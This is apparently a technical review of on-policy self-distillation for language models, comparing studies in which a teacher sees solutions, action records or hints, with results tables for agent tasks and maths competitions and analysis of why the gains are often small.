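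$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim \pi_S}\big[R(\hat y)\big]-\beta\,D(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T),$$

where R is the reward.

The two-door problem also arises in customer service, where an agent may need to look up a customer's ID number using an email address. A teacher that already has the number in its prompt can skip the lookup, so a student trained only to copy the teacher, without a reward, might learn to invent a number.

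Their main method, π-Distill, lets the teacher adapt as well. The teacher and student share one set of weights and train together. The teacher acts with z in its prompt and maximises its reward minus β times its divergence from the student, while the student learns from what the teacher did. In the door problem, a teacher that opens the right door at once gets a reward of 1, but its student can only guess, so the teacher's penalty is β log 2. If both look first, the teacher gets 0.9 and has no penalty. Looking scores higher when β is above 0.144, so the objective then favours demonstrations the student can copy. Training could still miss this solution if neither of them ever tried looking.

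The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for trip planning and retail customer service. The π-Distill figures are from the version that weights teacher and student training equally.

| | Trips, 4 billion | Shop, 4 billion | Trips, 8 billion | Shop, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6 | 5.0 | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 25.1 | 15.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 |
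| Fine-tuning on actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 26.4 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation with reward | 29.8 | 23.1 | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill | 33.8 | 22.6 | 41.1 | 30.6 |

The second row is also the self-distillation control, because a teacher without z would only repeat the student's predictions, as at JD.com. The gains of 3 to 14 points over that row therefore come from the larger model's actions. This is stronger evidence that z helps than the mathematics results are, although Penaloza and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the actions and report the best configurations.

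The comparison between these methods and the one in the third row, which had access to the larger model's reasoning, is less clear. On customer service, they score about the same. On trips, π-Distill is ahead by 7 and 9 points, but its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

z took three forms: the full actions, the tool names alone, and a hint that the model being trained wrote after reading the run. π-Distill generally did worse the further z initially moved the teacher from the student. For on-policy self-distillation, the amount of information mattered more, and the full actions usually worked best. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* also found that more detailed z generally worked better across three sets of agent tasks, though the gains were less consistent for models that reason at length.

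A z that makes the teacher worse at first can still be useful if the teacher trains too. On trip planning, the 8-billion-parameter model initially performed worse with hints in its prompt than without, but it learned to use them and outperformed reinforcement learning alone on the training tasks. The teacher can also learn to ignore z. This happened on the customer-service tasks when z was only the names of the tools and Penaloza and colleagues trained only the teacher. The teacher and student became nearly identical, and the result was worse than reinforcement learning without any z.

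## How much does a language model gain from a teacher that has seen the answer?

In mathematics, the gain is usually a few percentage points at most, and in several experiments the student did worse than with a teacher that saw only the problem. The early results for on-policy self-distillation were hard to interpret because the teacher often not only read a worked solution but also ran in Qwen3's thinking mode, while the student answered directly. Several teams have since trained the same student with and without giving the teacher the solution.

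### Six versions of one solution

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues assembled 5,319 maths problems, each with six versions of its solution, ranging in length from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace, including false starts. All six end with the same verified answer, so they differ only in the reasoning they show.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 1,536 of the problems. During training, the teacher ran in thinking mode and the student answered directly. The tests used thinking mode. One control teacher saw no solution, and another saw the answer to a different problem. The table gives gains in percentage points over the untrained model, which scored 80.2% on 384 test problems and 36.8% on 90 competition problems.

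| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Test problems, step 100 | Competitions, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0 | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Right answer only | 13 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Central idea | 76 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Key steps | 284 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Polished solution | 526 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | +2.5 | +3.6 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | +2.4 | +2.3 |

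Most of the student's gain appears even when the teacher sees no solution, and showing it a wrong answer works about as well as showing it no answer. The polished solution adds 1.3 points on the test problems (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but this gain is not significant after correcting for the six versions tested. Showing the teacher more reasoning didn't reliably help, and the full trace gave the worst results on the competitions.

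The solution helped more in SmolLM3-3B, an open model from a different family. At step 50, the student whose teacher saw the full trace was 2.6 points above the untrained model, and the student whose teacher saw no solution was 0.6 above. The 2.0-point difference comes from three training runs of each, and its interval excludes zero. By step 100 both students were worse than the untrained model, so the solution was only slowing the decline, to 2.2 points below with it compared with 5.3 without.

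The ranking also depends on the test mode and the checkpoint, so a study that reports only one of each could reach either ranking. When the SmolLM3 students had to answer directly at step 50, the one trained without a solution gained 13.2 points and the one trained with the full trace gained 2.6.

### When the student reasons at length

Zhang and colleagues then let the student think during training too, with the same teacher and solutions. At step 50, the Qwen students averaged 76.0%, compared with 83.6% for students that answered directly during training and 80.2% for the untrained model. SmolLM3 showed the same reversal, with 78.0% against 84.8%.

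This comparison changes the share of the answer that is trained on as well as the mode, because the loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens. That is all of a direct answer but only the start of a long one. Extending the loss to 4,096 tokens seemed to recover about four points, but that run's chosen checkpoint was at step 25 and the original's was at step 50. At the same step, the longer loss had an advantage of less than one point, so most of the apparent improvement came from stopping earlier.

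*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) also found losses when both models were in thinking mode. After 100 steps, three sizes of Qwen3 scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting level on five competitions.

*PAST* contradicts both results. It reports that standard on-policy self-distillation in thinking mode raised Qwen3-1.7B from 38.6% to 42.8% on three competitions, averaged over three runs. On competitions from the same years, Zhang's thinking student lost 6.6 points with the full trace as z. Differences in the training problems or solutions might explain the gap, but none of these papers tests that.

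### Is the thinking mode doing the teaching?

A teacher in thinking mode makes different predictions from a student that answers directly, even if both see only the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training the student on these predictions makes it easier for the model to use reasoning it is already capable of. Their largest gains were on problems that the model, before this training, never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode.

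Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage" and give stronger evidence for it. They paired a teacher that reasons before answering with a student that answers directly in both training and testing. After 100 steps, students scored higher when their teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. Only the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. Earlier, at step 20, the students whose teacher saw the solution had been ahead by 1 to 2 points.

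Shrestha and Tessier ran a similar comparison, training on either 10,000 maths problems or 10,000 science problems. The table gives percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, which always answered directly. Each score is the average of four tests.

| Teacher | Trained on maths | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Thinking, right solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
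| Thinking, problem only | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Not thinking, right solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Not thinking, another problem's solution | 67.6 | 53.7 |

Giving a thinking teacher the solution made no consistent difference at this size. At 4 billion parameters, it improved the scores on all three maths competitions, whereas Qiu and Agarwal found a large drop. The two set-ups use the same model, the same modes and nearly the same loss function, but different training problems. Shrestha and Tessier also trained for 300 steps and ran each condition only once. A gap as large as 15 points is hard to attribute to chance, though, so the problems and the kind of solution probably matter a lot.

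The thinking-mode account has limits too. Qiu and Agarwal trained students for about 16 passes on problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts at answering directly. Afterwards, the students solved 3% to 7% of them directly and 62% to 78% with thinking on. Training transferred very little of the ability they showed with thinking on to direct answers, although the problem sets were so small that 16 passes meant only 6 to 30 updates. The account also can't explain the gains in the last two rows of the table, where neither model was thinking.

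### Moving away from the teacher

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* claims that, in those cases, the cap Zhao and colleagues put on each token's contribution to the loss improves the student by making it less like the teacher.

In the earlier example, the student has written "6x" and gives "+" and "−" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Without a cap, the "+" term of the loss is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) = 0.53 and the "−" term is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = −0.16. A cap of 0.05 fixes the "+" term at 0.05, so it no longer affects training. The student can then lower the loss only by giving "−" more probability, so the update pushes it towards the sign to which the teacher gives a probability of only 0.1.

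The general result is that the capped loss has the same gradient as ordinary distillation towards a different target,

$$r_k = s_k\,[k \text{ not capped}] + Q\,p_k,$$

where Q is the teacher's total probability on the capped tokens. In the example, Q is 0.9 and the target is 0.45 for "+" and 0.55 for "−". A capped token always has a target below its current probability. With the cap at 0.05, the push towards "−" applies whenever the student gives "+" less than about 85%. The experiments in the paper use a much smaller cap, 0.0000001, so almost every token that the teacher prefers loses probability.

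Those experiments fit the algebra. Without a cap, the student moved closer to the teacher, and its answers became shorter and less accurate. Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 14.8% to 9.4%, and its answers shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. With the cap, the student moved away from the teacher, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.3% to 49.6% as its answers grew from 5,800 tokens to 13,200.

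The team then trained students to move away from the teacher, using a target proportional to p²/s, where p is the student's probability for a token and s is the teacher's. If the student gives "wait" and "so" 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the target is 0.9 and 0.1, which reverses the teacher's preferences. At full strength, every answer hit the 32,000-token limit unfinished within 60 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. A gentler version raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests from 47.6% to 74.7%, compared with 51.7% for the standard method.

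This is strong evidence that the length of reasoning drives much of the gain. But each result comes from one training run, and the team picked the best checkpoint by its score on the 30 AIME problems, which inflates that score more than the other six scores. The gain from the reversed training is also smaller than it seems. It brought Qwen3-1.7B to 41.0% on the 2024 AIME without thinking mode, but in Zhang's tests the model scored 47.2% on the same competition before this training, with thinking mode on.

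Longer responses alone are also not enough. When the teacher saw only the final answer and it matched the student's own, reversed training lengthened responses to about 32,700 tokens but raised the score by less than two points. Seeing the final answer mainly changed when the teacher was likely to stop, whereas seeing a full solution changed how likely it was to write words like "wait" and "check".

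### Solutions to other problems

If the teacher mainly changes how the student reasons, the solution it sees might not have to match the problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the teacher a worked example from a different problem and telling it that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. Averaged over three competitions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.4% before training, 31.1% after training with the right solutions and 41.4% after training with solutions to other problems.

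They then varied the example for the 4-billion-parameter model, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student. The averages below cover the same three competitions.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.7 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The right final answer | 15.3 |
| The right solution | 23.1 |
| Solutions to various other maths problems | 26.1 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5 |
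| That solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| A wordier version of that solution | 26.0 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

Showing the teacher the same algebra solution for every training problem worked better than showing it the correct solution to each one, and an error in the algebra solution did no harm. This is hard to explain as a transfer of knowledge. But the example does have to be substantial mathematics. When it was 1 + 1, the trained student wrote 19,000 tokens on average, about three times as many as with the algebra solution, and when it was physics, many answers repeated endlessly.

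The collapse in the second row is unexpected. A teacher that sees only the problem, in the same mode as the student, starts out identical to it, so the loss should be zero and the student should not change. Qiu and Agarwal report this result with a cap of 0.05. The loss in this experiment is also capped, and a very small cap could explain the collapse. A token would then count as capped as soon as the teacher gave it a slightly higher probability than the student did, and rounding errors alone would be enough to start pushing the student away from its own predictions.

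Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect. Accuracy fell by about two points when they replaced either the polished solution or the key steps with text of the same length from another problem. They tested with thinking on, where an untrained model already reasons at length and has less to gain from longer answers. In science, Shrestha and Tessier found no advantage for mismatched solutions at 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Mismatched solutions seem to help only students that answer maths problems directly. All of these comparisons come from single training runs, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

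### Does the solution discourage checking?

A teacher that has seen the solution has little reason to write "wait" or try an alternative. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, showing the teacher the solution lowered its log-probability of "wait" by 1.04 on average, which cuts the probability to about a third. Showing it the solution to a different problem had nearly the same effect. Among the tokens whose log-probability changed noticeably in both cases, more than 91% changed in the same direction.

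The suppression is real, but it doesn't by itself explain the losses in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues found it both when the student answered directly and improved, and when it reasoned at length and got worse. They also removed the training loss on words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in direct-answer training. The students used these words about as often as before, within 1%, and accuracy didn't improve. This rules out only the simplest remedy, because the teacher can still discourage rechecking through all the surrounding words.

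### Good solvers that teach badly

The teachers do use the solution, so ignoring it doesn't explain the failures. Qiu and Agarwal collected the problems that each model had failed in all 12 attempts. With the solution in its prompt, the 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 64% of its set, up from 1%. When given an attempt that already contained an error, it recovered 89% of the time with the solution and 66% without it.

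On-policy self-distillation needs a different skill, since the teacher has to judge the student's text. Asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, the teachers flagged only 13% to 26% of the flawed ones, even when given the correct solution. The divergence between teacher and student was also not reliably larger on wrong answers than on right ones. A teacher can recover from an error by using the solution to solve the problem again, without identifying the step that went wrong.

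In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found that the teacher's improvement did not carry over to the student. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has no thinking mode, and measured how many of 725 training problems the teacher solved in at least one of eight attempts. The share rose from 76% to 96% when the teacher saw the full solution, and to 99% when it saw a plan or a list of subproblems. Students of the full-solution, plan and subproblem teachers solved 56%, 56% and 63% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 66% for the untrained model. The size of the loss is doubtful, because in the paper's main comparison a student of the full-solution teacher scored 66.7%, the same as the untrained model.

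Their students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" about problems that came with no solution. To find the cause, Du and colleagues examined tokens to which the teacher assigned a probability at least seven times higher or lower than the student did. These were 1.2% of all tokens but accounted for 34% of the total disagreement. They then had the teacher continue writing from such points for up to 16 tokens. In 64 cases the continuation contained a recognisable correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily", and in 507 it referred openly to the hidden material. Much of the strongest training signal therefore pushes the student towards text that makes sense only to someone who has the solution.

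### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

The bit-string example from *PAST* is an extreme case of this split. The task is to write a string of identical bits, and the teacher always succeeds by repeating the last bit of the string the student has already written. The student can't know that bit in advance, so on average the teacher's advice is the same 50/50 guess the student already makes.

The general formula splits the distillation loss in two. Write x for everything the student can see so far, a for the next token and $\bar s$ for the teacher's prediction averaged over the possible values of z. Then

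$$\mathbb{E}\,D(s\,\|\,p) = I(a; z \mid x) + \mathbb{E}\,D(\bar s\,\|\,p).$$

No student can reduce the first term, because it comes from information the student lacks. In the example, the entire loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per bit is in the first term, so the student has nothing to learn from it, even though it looks large.

The task is easy because the student can always succeed by repeating its own first bit, which it can see. A teacher that did the same would also solve the task perfectly. Its advice from the second bit onwards would depend only on what the student has already written, so the student would learn the rule completely. Comparing how well the two teachers solve the task would not reveal this difference.

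*PAST* also proves what does get through. Let Q(x, a) be the student's chance of success if it writes a next and then continues in its usual way. The quantity

$$\sum_a (s_a - p_a)\,Q(x,a)$$

measures how much the teacher's advice would help at that point, and averaging over z preserves its mean. In a string of three bits that begins with 0, writing another 0 gives the student a one-half chance of success and writing a 1 gives it none. The teacher that repeats the first bit therefore has a value of 0.25 there. The one that repeats the last bit has +0.25 for half of the strings and −0.25 for the other half, which average to zero.

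The example applies more directly when z includes the student's own finished answer, as in *PAST*, than when z is a worked solution, which at least follows from the problem. *PAST* therefore trains the teacher as well as the student. When the student's answer was right, the teacher learns to stay close to the student's predictions. When it was wrong, the teacher learns to reach the right result without straying far from what the student might write. For Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the average score from 42.8% to 48.4%. Showing the finished answer to an untrained teacher added only 0.6 points, and training the teacher without showing it the answer added 0.1. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points in a single run, so the benefit at larger sizes is uncertain.

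### Which hints help

A partial hint could work better than a full solution if the teacher's advice has to be something the student can follow. Du and colleagues broke each solution into steps and recorded which steps depend on which. After the student answered, a model checked which steps the student had reached, and the teacher saw only those steps and the ones that came next.

Showing the teacher only the earlier steps of a solution, instead of the full solution, raised the share of problems solved in eight attempts from 62.2% to 68.9%, averaged over three competitions. Showing it all the steps also gave 62.2%, so the gain came from withholding the later steps rather than from the format. The gain was six more problems out of 90, from one training run.

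For maths, shorter solutions have generally done at least as well as long ones. The polished solution was the best of Zhang's six versions and a tenth as long as the full trace, and Ichihara's 204-token algebra example outperformed a 742-token version. In the earlier results on agents, though, the more detailed record of actions usually worked best. An agent's actions can contain things the student wouldn't work out for itself, such as which tool to call, while the later pages of a mathematical argument mostly contain steps the student can't use yet.

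### Choosing which advice to follow

Another approach keeps the full solution but reduces its influence at some tokens. Du and colleagues weight each strong disagreement by how surprising the teacher's next few words are to the student. If L is the average surprise (minus the log-probability) and β the preferred level, the weight is

$$w = \frac{L}{\beta}\,e^{\,1-L/\beta}.$$

With β = 1, the weight is 1 at L = 1, but only about 0.25 at L = 0.1 and 0.2 at L = 4. The weight is low at both ends because predictable advice adds little and very surprising advice usually depends on the hidden solution. In an audit of about 15,000 continuations, 91% of those with L of at least 4 referred to hidden material. This weighting alone raised the three-competition average from 62.2% to 67.8%, and adding the partial hints raised it to 70.0%.

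*Purified OPSD*, which Qiu and Agarwal tested independently, estimates which part of the teacher's prediction comes from the solution alone and discounts it. To do this, it compares the teacher with one copy of the model that sees the solution but not the problem, and another that sees only the problem. In thinking mode, the purified method gained 0.7 to 1.9 points, while the standard method lost 1.9 to 3.6. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 55.8% before training, 52.4% after training with the standard target, and 58.5% with the purified target and nothing else changed. On two sets of programming problems, the purified method finished 4.5 and 6.6 points ahead of the standard one.

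This is the best evidence that, in mathematics, a student can learn something from a teacher that has seen the solution. Both models were in thinking mode, so without the solution the teacher would have been identical to the student, and the gain can't come from a difference in mode. The gain is small, though, and much of the method's advantage comes from avoiding damage.

Other attempts at selection did less well. Ichihara and colleagues describe a variant that weights positions by how reliable the teacher seems to be there, which assumes that one can estimate reliability. Qiu and Agarwal tested how hard this is at 135 positions where the teacher and student preferred different tokens. Choosing the better token in hindsight would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points, but a model they trained to choose in advance did no better than chance. The teacher's predictions contain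 useful advice, but so far it has been easier to filter out obviously bad advice than to identify good advice.

### Feedback and documents

The teacher's extra context can also be an assessment of the student's own attempt. *PAST* compares its method with two others that build the teacher's context from the student's answer and whether it was right. With Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, these two reached 44.0% and 45.4%, against 42.8% when the teacher saw only the solution and 48.4% for *PAST*. This ordering suggests that adding information about the student's attempt to the solution helps. But Feng and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and their result for the solution alone conflicts with the losses in the other two studies.

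Privileged context most clearly helps when it contains facts the model doesn't have. In an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues on articles about the disasters of 2025, the model answered none of the questions before training and almost all of them afterwards. A teacher without the articles would have known no more than the student, so the model's existing reasoning ability can't explain the gain. When a model can already solve maths problems 80% of the time by thinking longer, seeing a solution can add far less, and a change in reasoning habits is much easier to mistake for learning.
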